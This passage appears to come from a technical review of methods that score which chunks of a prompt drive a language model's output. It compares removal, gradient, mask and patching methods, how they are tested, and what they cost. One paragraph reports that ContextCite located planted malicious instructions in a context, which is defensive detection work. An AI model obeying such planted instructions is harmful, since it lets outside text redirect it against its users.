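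The destroying mask and the corruption scores select only C, because it is the only chunk that is necessary for the answer. The preserving mask returns C and a copy of the fact, because the answer requires C and at least one copy. The two results are consistent, and someone who wants to shorten the prompt needs the second one.

Restoring one chunk at a time identifies no important chunks, because no chunk is sufficient alone, but restoring A and C together brings f back to 6.

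The tie in the preserving mask matters when the weights are rounded to 0 or 1. If the optimiser starts with every weight at 1, the penalty pushes A and B down equally until each reaches 0.5. Rounding both down then deletes the fact and takes f from 6 to 0, while rounding both up keeps a redundant copy.

Arora and colleagues tested both directions on components. They usually train by replacing the low-ranked components and optimizing to keep the original answer. They also trained one version by replacing the high-ranked components and optimizing for the other answer, and another by picking one of these two directions at random at each step. The two single-direction versions each did best when the test replaced components in the same way as their training. So a ranking of which components are sufficient for an answer may not be a good ranking of which are necessary, even with the same algorithm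 and data.

### The layer

Late patching gives every chunk in the example, including C, a score of 0. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) show the same effect building up in a real model in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 whether a goal was short-term or long-term, using 160 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the goal was cooking dinner for the family in one prompt and becoming a top chef in the other. They restored the residual stream at one position and one of the model's 36 layers at a time.

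Restoring tokens of the goal had an effect in layers 0 to 19. Restoring the words "short-term or long-term" in the question had an effect in layers 12 to 26, although the words were identical in both versions. From layer 20, the effect shifted to the last token, where recovery rose from below 10% to about 80% by layer 27. This experiment compares positions in the text, so it is directly relevant to chunk scores. A researcher who patched at layer 10 would conclude that the goal decides the answer, while one who patched at layer 30 would find almost no effect anywhere before the last token.

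Both scores would correctly show where the information is at the patched depth, but the late-layer score is a bad estimate of how much a piece of text mattered. That estimate should come from patching at the embeddings.

### What practitioners see

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution tools. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

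The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. In their text experiment, they scored single words for a news-topic classifier built on an LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformer. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. This figure overstates the disagreement, because if one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other's order, the two lists share 10 of 11 words but no positions. The correlations between whole rankings were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between Kernel SHAP and the others.

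Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when the scores differ substantially. In the four-chunk example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value have a Spearman correlation of 0.82. Yet leave-one-out gives A and B scores of zero, while the Shapley value gives them a combined third of the total.

Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found fits the causes above. On tabular data about criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions relative to a reference, so there is no reason to expect the two pairs to match.

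The size of the units being scored may also affect how well methods agree. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions and had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other, while integrated gradients and noise-averaged gradients scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. If unit size explains the difference, methods might agree fairly well on chunks, which are closer to regions than to pixels. But the two comparisons involve different methods, so unit size may not be the reason.

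In one study, people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by letting developers adjust the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This may produce more consistent explanations, but agreement about a retrained model doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right.

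### Agreement on sentences

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant measurement for chunks, because it scored sentences in written reasoning. It used 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, written by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. One method blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. Another had the model rewrite the solution 100 times from that sentence onwards, and measured how often each later sentence still appeared, in substance, when the new sentence had a different meaning from the original.

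Scores from blocking attention and scores from rewriting had an average Spearman correlation of 0.20. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions and rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues explain that blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while rewriting also captures effects that pass through sentences in between. The higher correlation for nearby sentences supports this. They call the correlations substantial given that rewriting is random, but that seems generous, since at 0.20 one score is a weak predictor of the other. Correlating the scores from two halves of the 100 rewrites would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

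The two methods also differ in their effect on later text. Blocking attention to a sentence leaves that text unchanged, so a later restatement can still supply the sentence's content, while rewriting the sentence usually changes the restatement too. Neither method explains a single fixed scalar, so the result may not apply exactly to scores that do.

A third measure in the same paper reverses the ranking of sentence types. The researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence, made it answer at once, and compared the answers. Calculations scored highest on this measure, but plans and expressions of doubt scored higher than calculations when the model could rewrite the rest of the solution. These results are compatible because a calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but if the plan already leads to that calculation, the model will usually repeat it when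 rewriting the rest.

### Agreement on components

The remaining comparisons concern a model's internal components, so they are only indirect evidence about chunks.

Arora and colleagues compared how different methods rank attention heads and feedforward blocks. The weaker gradient methods clearly disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution about the feedforward blocks but not the attention heads. Expected gradients, AttnLRP, learned masks and patching one component at a time gave rankings much closer to Matryoshka Attribution's. Disagreement is therefore uneven across a model, so a single correlation for the whole ranking might not show where the methods differ.

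Even the methods that mostly agreed disagreed in some cases. In GPT-2 small, one attention head belongs to the published circuit for working out which of two people received something. It scored high under Matryoshka Attribution, AttnLRP and the older mask methods, but among the lowest under integrated gradients, expected gradients and single patches. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since other heads could make up for the loss of this one, but something else probably contributes. Redundancy alone would put the head's single-patch score near zero, not among the lowest, and integrated gradients gave some credit to redundant chunks in the example.

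Methods from the same family tend to agree more with each other than with other methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for a model's internal features on film reviews. The scores from two gradient methods correlated strongly with each other but only moderately with those from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the approximation more directly by running both real patching and a version of attribution patching based on integrated gradients on the same prompts. The prompts gave the model a time horizon and asked it to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Both methods identified attention in layers 21 to 24 and feedforward blocks in layers 31 and 35 as important.

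Gradient scores and real patching gave different results for the attention outputs. According to the gradient scores, restoring these outputs in layers 19 to 24 helped a lot and corrupting them did little harm. But with real patches on 71 pairs of prompts, corrupting the two most important attention layers, 21 and 24, did much more harm than restoring them did good. The gradient scores also predicted that restoring the attention output at layer 25 would hurt, but with real patches this was one of the few places where restoring helped more than corrupting hurt.

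Where the gradient scores and activation patching disagree, the patching result is right, because both are supposed to give the effect of the same patch, in the same direction and on the same prompts. The researchers regard differences between their methods as informative because each method measures something slightly different, but that reasoning doesn't fit this pair. At least part of the contrast between the gradient scores for restoring and corrupting must come from how the study computed them, since exact integrated gradients over one path would give the same scores in both directions, apart from the sign. The gradients were good enough to show which layers to examine, but not whether those layers were necessary or sufficient for the model's output.

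## How are chunk scores tested, and which methods come out best?

A chunk's true importance isn't known, so researchers test scores by altering the input, running the model, and checking whether the target changes as the scores predict. Methods that measure different quantities can't all do well on the same test, so the choice of test often determines which method does best. In published comparisons on chunks, removal methods have usually come first, ahead of gradient and attention scores, partly because most of the tests also remove text.

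### Five tests

The simplest test deletes the k highest-scoring chunks and measures the fall in the response's log-probability:

drop(k) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without its top k chunks, Q).

A larger drop is better. Only the choice of chunks affects the score, so a method that picks the right three gets the maximum score even if it ranks them in the wrong order.

To take order into account, the experimenter repeats this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, plots the drops, and computes the area under the curve. Suppose three chunks have separate effects of 3, 1 and 0. Removing them in that order gives drops of 3, 4 and 4, which add up to 11. The reverse order gives 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 5.

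The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from work on training data, tests how well chunk scores predict the effect of random deletions. The experimenter deletes many random sets of chunks and, for each deletion, adds up the scores of the remaining chunks. The result is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response. The test covers every chunk, not just the top few. It can't detect whether the scores are all too large or too small by the same factor, because doubling them all leaves the ranks unchanged.

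Researchers can delete all but the top-scoring chunks to test whether those chunks are enough to produce the same output. They can also plant a piece of text that must determine the answer, such as a made-up password, and check whether it gets a high score. This test comes closest to having a known right answer, but it covers only artificial inputs.

The parcel example from the previous section shows how the tests can differ. The target there is 6 if the input contains C and at least one of the two copies, A and B, and 0 otherwise, whether or not D is present.

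| Method | Drop after removing the top chunk | Target with only the top two chunks | Correlation over all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 4 on average | 0.77 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Linear fit | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Restoring one chunk when all are absent | 1.5 on average | 2 on average | undefined |

Leave-one-out gives A, B and D a score of 0. If we use its scores to choose two chunks to keep, we keep C and one of those three at random, and lose the answer a third of the time. Restoring one chunk gives all four a score of 0. These scores are correct, but they rank the chunks no better than a random order would.

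### Tests that a method wins by construction

Leave-one-out always achieves the largest possible drop on the top-1 removal test, because the drop from deleting a chunk equals that chunk's leave-one-out score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out an oracle for k = 1.

The guarantee no longer holds when two chunks are deleted (k = 2). Suppose the input contains two copies of a fact, and each scores 0 because deleting it alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the log-probability by 3. Two minor sentences score 0.5 and 0.4, and their effects are independent. Leave-one-out selects the minor sentences, for a drop of 0.9, even though deleting the two copies would produce a larger one.

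The linear datamodeling score gives ContextCite a similar advantage. ContextCite fits its weights to contexts with random sets of sentences missing, and the test measures its predictions on more contexts of that kind. ContextCite predicts log-odds while the test uses probabilities, but this doesn't affect the ranks. A high score shows that a linear model fits random deletions well, but such a model can still mispredict a single deletion, as the parcel example showed.

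Huang and Chan make the same point about Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. They note that in theory no method should score higher than it in a deletion test that measures changes in probability. Learned masks can also be trained on the measure later used to rank them. In the tests by Arora and colleagues on attention heads and feedforward blocks, Matryoshka Attribution scored highest on all ten tasks, but it maximises the logit difference used to compute that score.

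A circular test is sometimes appropriate. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* aims to estimate leave-one-out values with fewer runs, so comparing its estimates with the exact values is the right test. The paper objects that surrogate models and gradients have no formal guarantee of accuracy when used to estimate these values. But outperforming other methods on a removal test isn't evidence that removal is the right definition of importance.

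### The ContextCite comparison

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared methods for scoring sentences, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. These were HotpotQA, TyDi QA, which asks questions about a whole Wikipedia article, and CNN DailyMail, which has news stories to summarise. The models were Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They scored the context separately for each sentence of a response and averaged the results.

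They tested ContextCite against four baseline methods:

- leave-one-out scores
- attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers and added up over each sentence's tokens
- gradient norms, which here add up the absolute values of all the gradient's entries for a sentence
- the similarity between the meanings of the source sentence and the generated one, according to a separate embedding model.

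With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every method it was compared with, both on the linear datamodeling score and when the top one, three or five sentences were removed. More runs, up to 256, could improve its results further.

Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so success on one model is no reason to trust it on another. Two models are too few to show how often attention fails. The comparison may also be a little unfair to attention and gradients, because adding up non-negative token scores favours long sentences. It would have been an obvious step to test averaging over tokens too.

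Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the context, some written by hand and others found by optimisation. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that it can find such instructions, but they are an easy case because a successful attack changes the whole answer and the planted text appears only once in the context.

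Another experiment gave Llama 3 8B the same question again with only the highest-scoring sentences as context. Its answers improved on HotpotQA with the top 2 to 16 sentences, and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the top 8 to 128. This shows that the scores are useful, but it doesn't quite test their faithfulness, because if the shortened context turns a wrong answer into a right one, the output is no longer the one the scores were meant to explain.

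### Scores that keep more words

Some tests use a method's own scores to set how much text to remove. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023, treat each token's score as a probability. Soft-NS tests sufficiency. It keeps the embedding of a token scored 0.8 in 80% of random draws and replaces it with zeros in the rest. Soft-NC tests comprehensiveness, or how much damage losing the high-scoring tokens does, so it zeroes the same token's embedding in 80% of draws. Both tests compare the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from zeroing the entire input.

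Huang and Chan found that this favors methods whose scores are high on average. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
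| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every established method because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods. Keeping more words gives the model more information, whichever words they are.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed value π. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0 average 0.21. With α = 0.5 they become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.35. The scores stay in the same order, but every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

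With the correction, random scores came last on the sufficiency test for both Llama and Mistral 7B, as they should, and no method clearly led. On the comprehensiveness test, Grad-ELLM had the best average for each model, but random scores still beat some established methods. Random scores averaged 0.779 for one model, against 0.768 for attention and 0.766 for Value Zeroing, and 0.499 for the other, against 0.493 for gradient times input. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more than half of the text to do the task.

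Grad-ELLM's lead is uncertain because Huang and Chan tuned it on the same evaluation used to compare the methods. For each dataset and model, they tried five settings for the number of layers it uses and kept the best. Its lead over the next method was 0.032 on one model and only 0.003 on the other, which this tuning could easily have produced.

The correction also leaves the zeroed embeddings in place, which are off-distribution for an ordinary model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh avoid them by rewriting the highest-scoring tokens until the answer flips, up to 50% of the tokens. On short film-review sentences, a fine-tuned Gemma-2b's answer flipped after 32% to 36% of the tokens were rewritten using gradient norms as scores, and after 33% to 37% using scores from erasing one token at a time. Integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and random scores all needed about 44% to 46%. On news topics, every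 method, including random scores, needed 42% to 47%.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed integrated gradients by averaging gradients at only five points along the path, far fewer than the 20 to 300 its inventors usually needed, so this result doesn't show that the method is no better than chance in general. The good result for gradient norms is more informative, since it came from fluent text and a test that doesn't measure the gradient itself.

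These experiments score tokens, but tests of chunk scores can also remove more text for one method than for another. This can happen when a test removes every sentence with a positive score, because methods can give positive scores to different numbers of sentences. Removing each method's top three sentences avoids the problem if the sentences have similar lengths.

### A password in a long text

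In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang and colleagues tested gradient, removal and attention scores on long inputs. They hid a sentence containing a made-up password in unrelated prose, at positions from 10% to 90% of the way through, and asked for the password at the end. They first checked that the model answered correctly. They then measured the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question, since everything else should score about zero.

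They compared these results with a control that gives every token the same score. In a separate test, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and measured how often the model still answered questions correctly. The hit ratios are for LLaMA2-7B, and the last column gives accuracy for Qwen3-14B with 10% of the tokens left.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 4,000 tokens | Accuracy with 10% of tokens kept |
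|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 41.0% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 41.2% |
| TokenSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 17.7% | 5.2% | – |
| AtMan (suppresses attention to tokens) | 19.9% | 4.3% | 54.1% |
| AT2 (linear model of attention) | 21.2% | 6.6% | 56.0% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 65.1% |

At 4,000 tokens, the scores from the two gradient methods are about as good as giving every chunk the same score. In the pruning test, though, these methods preserve more than ten times as many correct answers as the control. Zhang and colleagues take the hit ratios to show that existing methods collapse on long inputs, but the pruning results don't fit that conclusion.

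The two results can both be true because the hit ratio adds up scores, while pruning uses only their order. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.001 each and 100 relevant tokens score 0.05 each. The irrelevant scores add up to 10 and the relevant ones to 5, so the hit ratio is 33%. But the relevant tokens all rank first, so keeping the top 1% of tokens would keep all the evidence.

A hit ratio at the level of chance needs a further explanation, since 33% is still far above the 1% that equal scores would get here. A chance-level ratio means that relevant tokens score no higher on average than irrelevant ones, which a few very large errors can cause. For example, a text of 4,000 tokens might have 75 relevant tokens that score 0.05, 200 irrelevant ones that score 0.96, and 3,725 other irrelevant ones that score 0.001. The hit ratio is then 1.9%, the same as chance. The top 400 tokens still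 include all 75 relevant ones, so pruning 90% of the text removes none of them, although pruning 95% would remove them all.

The published results are consistent with this. With gradient norms, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 10.1% when the share of tokens removed rose from 90% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues also report that misplaced scores cluster on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of", though the example they show in detail comes from AT2. The explanation is still a guess, because the two tests used different models and texts, and gradients may have worked better in the second.

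The assumption that the irrelevant text has no influence is also too strong. Deleting a filler paragraph shifts the text around it, so the paragraph's true effect may be slightly positive or negative. Over thousands of tokens, these effects could add up to a large share of the total score, so even exact leave-one-out scores probably wouldn't put exactly 100% of the total on the relevant text. Attention Bias Optimization should do well on a measure of concentration because it penalises high biases, but more than half of its total score fell outside the relevant text at every length.

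For chunks, the rank of the planted passage is a better measure than its share of the total. Rank doesn't depend on how many other passages get weak scores, and it shows whether a reader who checks the top few passages will find the right one. Shares also discard the size of the scores. When Trinh and colleagues convert leave-one-out scores to shares of the positive total, scores of 0.03 and 0.01 become the same shares as 3 and 1. If the model barely needs the context, the resulting labels may depend on noise.

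*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses another share-based test. Each of the test's 2,000 paragraphs begins with unrelated text and ends with the evidence needed to answer a question. The measure rises with scores on the second part and falls with scores on the first. The paper's own method, which uses second derivatives, outperformed a group of methods that included ContextCite. But because the evidence is always in the second part, a method that favours later tokens for any reason will do well. Swapping the two parts in half of the paragraphs would have controlled for this.

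### Steps of written reasoning

The most thorough test on reasoning steps comes from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their method, AttriCoT, scores how much each sentence of the question and each step of the reasoning affected every later step:

1. Split the question, the reasoning and the final answer into units.
2. Delete one unit at a time and run the model on the remaining text, without generating anything new.
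3. Record the average log-probability per token of each unit that follows the gap.
4. For each of these later units, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present. The weights are the scores.

A single run with one unit removed shows that unit's effect on all later units, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units. Without a penalty on large weights, the fitted weights are leave-one-out scores averaged per token. The linear model makes a difference only in a second version, AttriCoT-2x, which adds an equal number of runs with two random units removed.

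Wei and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and three models that DeepSeek distilled from its own reasoning model. For each step, they deleted up to the top-scoring 20% of earlier units and measured the area under the curve of log-probability drops. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
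| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors masking | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best result from prompting | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Best attention intervention | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

Thought Anchors masking is the attention-blocking method of Bogdan and colleagues. Wei and colleagues tried it with and without taking the logarithm of the change in predictions, and the table shows the version without the logarithm, which did better. AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than that version. For prompting, they asked a language model to rank the units by importance, using the model that wrote the reasoning, a version of the same model without reasoning training where possible, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. AttriCoT scored 41% to 131% higher than the best of these, so asking a model which steps mattered worked much worse than deleting them.

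The attention intervention sets a unit's attention weights to zero in a single layer, then sends the result to the output through a short network instead of the remaining layers. Wei and colleagues tested this method only on GSM8K, where AttriCoT scored about 1.9 to 2.9 times as high. They left the attention intervention out of the other comparisons because it did badly on GSM8K.

The other datasets were MATH500 (harder maths), MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 fields), GPQA-Diamond (postgraduate science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). On the first three, AttriCoT led Thought Anchors masking by 9% to 21%. On ZebraLogic the two were nearly equal, with AttriCoT up to 4% ahead on three models and 0.2% behind on Qwen3-8B.

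Wei and colleagues conclude that AttriCoT is the more faithful method, but part of its lead comes from how the test measures faithfulness. AttriCoT scores a unit by how much the log-probability falls when the unit is removed, and the test measures the same fall. Thought Anchors uses the KL divergence, which is large whenever the predictions change, even if the original text becomes more likely. For example, deleting a misleading step might make the next step more likely. The misleading step would then get a high Thought Anchors score and a negative AttriCoT score, and removing it would count against Thought Anchors in the test. The result is good evidence that AttriCoT predicts log-probability drops better, but not that KL divergence is a worse measure of influence.

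AttriCoT-2x used twice as many runs as the standard version and usually did better, but by about 1% at most. The small gain may mean that interactions between steps are weak, but this experiment had little chance of detecting them, because two randomly chosen steps are unlikely to be copies of each other and a linear fit has no term for interactions.

### Removal, gradients and attention on the same sentences

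*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) has the widest comparison on chunks. It introduces ESCI, a method for explaining language models when only their text is available. ESCI trains a small network to recognise which prompts and responses from a model belong together, then trains a second network to pick the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the response. The second network's training favours selections that match well on their own and leave behind text that matches badly, and it penalises selecting too much. This is a learned mask with both a keep and a remove objective, but it explains the small stand-in network instead of the language model.

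One test compared ESCI with methods that need more access, using biographies that models wrote from lists of single facts. For each method, the model wrote a new biography without any of the sentences that had received a positive score. Another model then judged whether the new text still implied the original target sentence. In the first column below, a lower score is better. The second column shows how often each method's top sentence was among the two with the highest leave-one-out scores.

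| Method | Target still implied after removal (Gemma 2 9B) | Top sentence matches leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, using log-probabilities | 0.547 | 76% |
| ESCI | 0.572 | 58% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.588 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.636 | 25% |
| GradientSHAP (averaged gradients) | 0.656 | 49% |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.859 | 43% |
| Attention rollout (attention traced through all layers) | 0.859 | 12% |

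Removal methods and ESCI perform best, followed by gradients, then attention. With about 15 sentences in a prompt, a random choice would match leave-one-out roughly 13% of the time if no scores were tied. Gradient methods are clearly better than chance at finding the sentences whose deletion matters, but they often miss them. Attention rollout is no better than chance.

A good selection should preserve the target when the model writes from the selected sentences alone. Rezaee and colleagues calculate a "faithfulness gap" by subtracting the score after removing the selected sentences from the score after keeping only those sentences. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.149 for LIME, 0.123 for leave-one-out and 0.108 for ESCI. These differences are small, and all three methods scored far above random selection, which had a gap of −0.244.

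The comparison with random selection is weaker than it looks because the random control chose only a few sentences. A few sentences preserve little when kept and destroy little when removed, so the gap is negative even if the choice is no worse than average. A random half of the sentences would have a gap near zero, since the selected and rejected halves are interchangeable. As with Soft-NS, the result depends on how much text each method selects, which Rezaee and colleagues didn't equalise.

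The same problem may explain the poor results for attention. Attention weights are always above zero, so a rule that selects every positive score should select nearly every sentence. The model would have almost nothing left to write from, and its new biography could be about anyone. The judging model could only answer "implies" or "contradicts", so its verdict on unrelated text means little. Selecting the same number of sentences for each method would make the test fairer.

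Rezaee and colleagues judged the methods on meaning because they argue that log-probability tests are circular and unfairly favor methods that measure log-probabilities. This concern is reasonable when the methods have different aims. But if the scalar target is the log-probability of a fixed response, the scores should predict that number. A newly written biography instead shows what the model would have said without the sentences.

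The most striking difference between the tests involves a simple program that matches strings of characters and never looks at the model. Its faithfulness gap for Llama was 0.725 when the measure was log-probability, but only 0.060 when it was implied meaning. Circularity doesn't explain this difference either, because the program has no access to the log-probability. The biographies repeat many facts word for word, so keeping the sentence with the same words really does make those exact words likely again.

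### Which methods have met in the same test

Removal and gradient methods have been compared with each other most often. Besides the studies above, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares several versions of sentence removal with attention and 20-step integrated gradients. One version replaces sentences with end-of-text markers, and another replaces them with text from a different model. The paper mainly tests whether adding a graph of the links between reasoning steps improves each method.

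The table lists comparisons between the four families.

| Families compared | On chunks | On tokens or components |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and gradients | Cohen-Wang and colleagues; Rezaee and colleagues | Huang and Chan; Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh |
| Removal and learned masks | Rezaee and colleagues, with a mask for a stand-in network | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gradients and learned masks | Rezaee and colleagues, with the same limitation | Zhang and colleagues; Arora and colleagues |
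| Activation patching and another family | None | Im and colleagues; Arora and colleagues |

None of these studies tests activation patching, so none covers all four families on chunks. There is also no chunk-level test comparing the other families with a mask that is learned by optimising the language model's own output.

A second experiment by Im and colleagues comes closest to linking patching with another family of methods on text. They swapped activations between runs with and without the suggestion in the prompt, at tokens that often had high gradient scores. Patching the two main groups of tokens together recovered 16.2% of the change in predictions for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Across their tests, this was about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens recovered. The gradient scores therefore found better places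 to patch than chance would, although most of the effect came from elsewhere. The study didn't rank chunks by patching and compare that order with the gradient ranking.

One practical reason patching is absent is that it needs a matched second version of the input. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang and colleagues had to pad their texts, write questions to a fixed template and insert a phrase at matching positions. Public datasets such as HotpotQA contain only one version of each document, which is enough for removal and gradients.

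A fair test could use two versions of every chunk in a context, with different facts but the same number of tokens. Leave-one-out would swap one chunk's text, integrated gradients would follow the path between the versions, a learned mask would mix their embeddings, and patching would copy activations from one to the other. All four methods would then share a reference input and a scalar target. Swapping both single chunks and random sets of chunks would show which methods predict the effects of each kind of swap.

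## What does each method cost, and what access to the model does it need?

On the same input, the four families of methods would take anywhere from two passes through the model to several thousand. For an input of d chunks and a model of L layers, the table counts forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and backward passes. The worked figures assume 20 random orders for the Shapley value, 50 steps for integrated gradients and 300 steps for the learned mask. These settings are plausible, but some inputs will need more.

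| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | With 100 chunks and 32 layers | Memory | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | 0 | 101 forward | Ordinary run | Log-probabilities |
| Linear fit over n random subsets | n | 0 | 32 to 256 forward | Ordinary run | Log-probabilities |
| Shapley value over e random orders | about e·d | 0 | about 2,000 forward | Ordinary run | Log-probabilities |
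| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 1 forward, 1 backward | Values inside every layer | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients, m steps | m | m | 50 forward, 50 backward | Values inside every layer | Gradients |
| Learned mask, s steps | s | s | 300 forward, 300 backward | Values inside every layer | Gradients |
| Activation patching, every chunk and layer | dL + 2 | 0 | 3,202 forward | Saved residual streams | Activations |
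| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward | Values inside every layer | Gradients and activations |

Splitting the same text into more chunks doesn't increase the compute a gradient method needs, but each extra chunk adds one run to leave-one-out and one run per layer to patching.

Suppose each chunk has 50 tokens and the residual stream has 4,096 two-byte entries at each position. Saving the residual stream at every position after each of the 32 layers takes about 1.3 gigabytes. A backward pass also needs values from inside each layer, including the wider vectors of the feedforward part, so it takes several times as much memory. Software can save memory by discarding some values and recomputing them later, but this can add the work of another forward pass.

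Activation patching takes less work than 3,202 full runs. A patch after layer 20 leaves the first 20 layers unchanged, so the run can start from the values saved there. Values at positions before the patched chunk don't change either, so they can also be reused. Each saving roughly halves the average work, so the total is equivalent to about 800 full runs. Patching only every fourth layer would reduce it to about 200.

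Removal can score the input chunks separately for each claim in a response without extra runs, because each run gives the log-probability of every response token. Gradient methods need at least one backward pass per claim, and a learned mask needs a new search for each claim. Removal runs are also independent, so a user with enough hardware can do them all at once, while each step of a mask search depends on the previous one.

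### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out scores by reusing cached results, scoring large chunks before smaller ones, and using smaller models.

The cache holds attention's keys and values, the vectors at each position that later positions use. In a left-to-right model these depend only on earlier text, so removing chunk 60 doesn't change the keys and values of the first 59 chunks. With the cache, the removal runs for 100 chunks process 4,950 chunks of text instead of 9,900. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors. In practice, caching made the computation 1.6 times as fast, compared with a theoretical factor of two.

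AttriBoT first removes each paragraph in turn and keeps only the paragraphs whose removal has the largest effects. It then removes each sentence in turn from the shortened text. For a text with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, the first step processes 10 × 90 = 900 sentences. If two paragraphs remain, the second step processes 20 × 19 = 380. The total is 1,280, which is 7.7 times less than the 9,900 for removing each sentence in turn from the full text.

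This assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the two correlated at 0.97. That is reassuring for most paragraphs, but a few large effects can produce a high correlation even if the method fails on repeated facts. If two paragraphs give a bridge's opening year, the search may discard both. If it keeps only one, the sentence with the year will look essential because its copy is gone.

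The smaller model, or proxy, scores the response that the large model wrote, so it doesn't have to produce the same answer itself. Llama 3.1 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70B model's and took about a ninth of the compute. A model with 1 billion parameters still reached 0.88. The proxy can also make a shortlist for the large model to rescore. The 8B model's top ten sentences included 85% of the sentences whose scores stood out under the 70B model. Proxies from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B, did somewhat worse.

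Together, these shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times as fast, and up to 30 times as fast as generating the response. At the 300-fold speed-up, mean average precision on HotpotQA, which is high when the relevant sentences rank near the top, was 10% lower than with exact leave-one-out scores. The relevant sentences were those people had marked as necessary, so the 10% drop measures lost agreement with human labels. The error in estimating the large model's scores is probably bigger, since Liu and colleagues report that the fast scores stayed closer to the human labels than to the large model's own scores.

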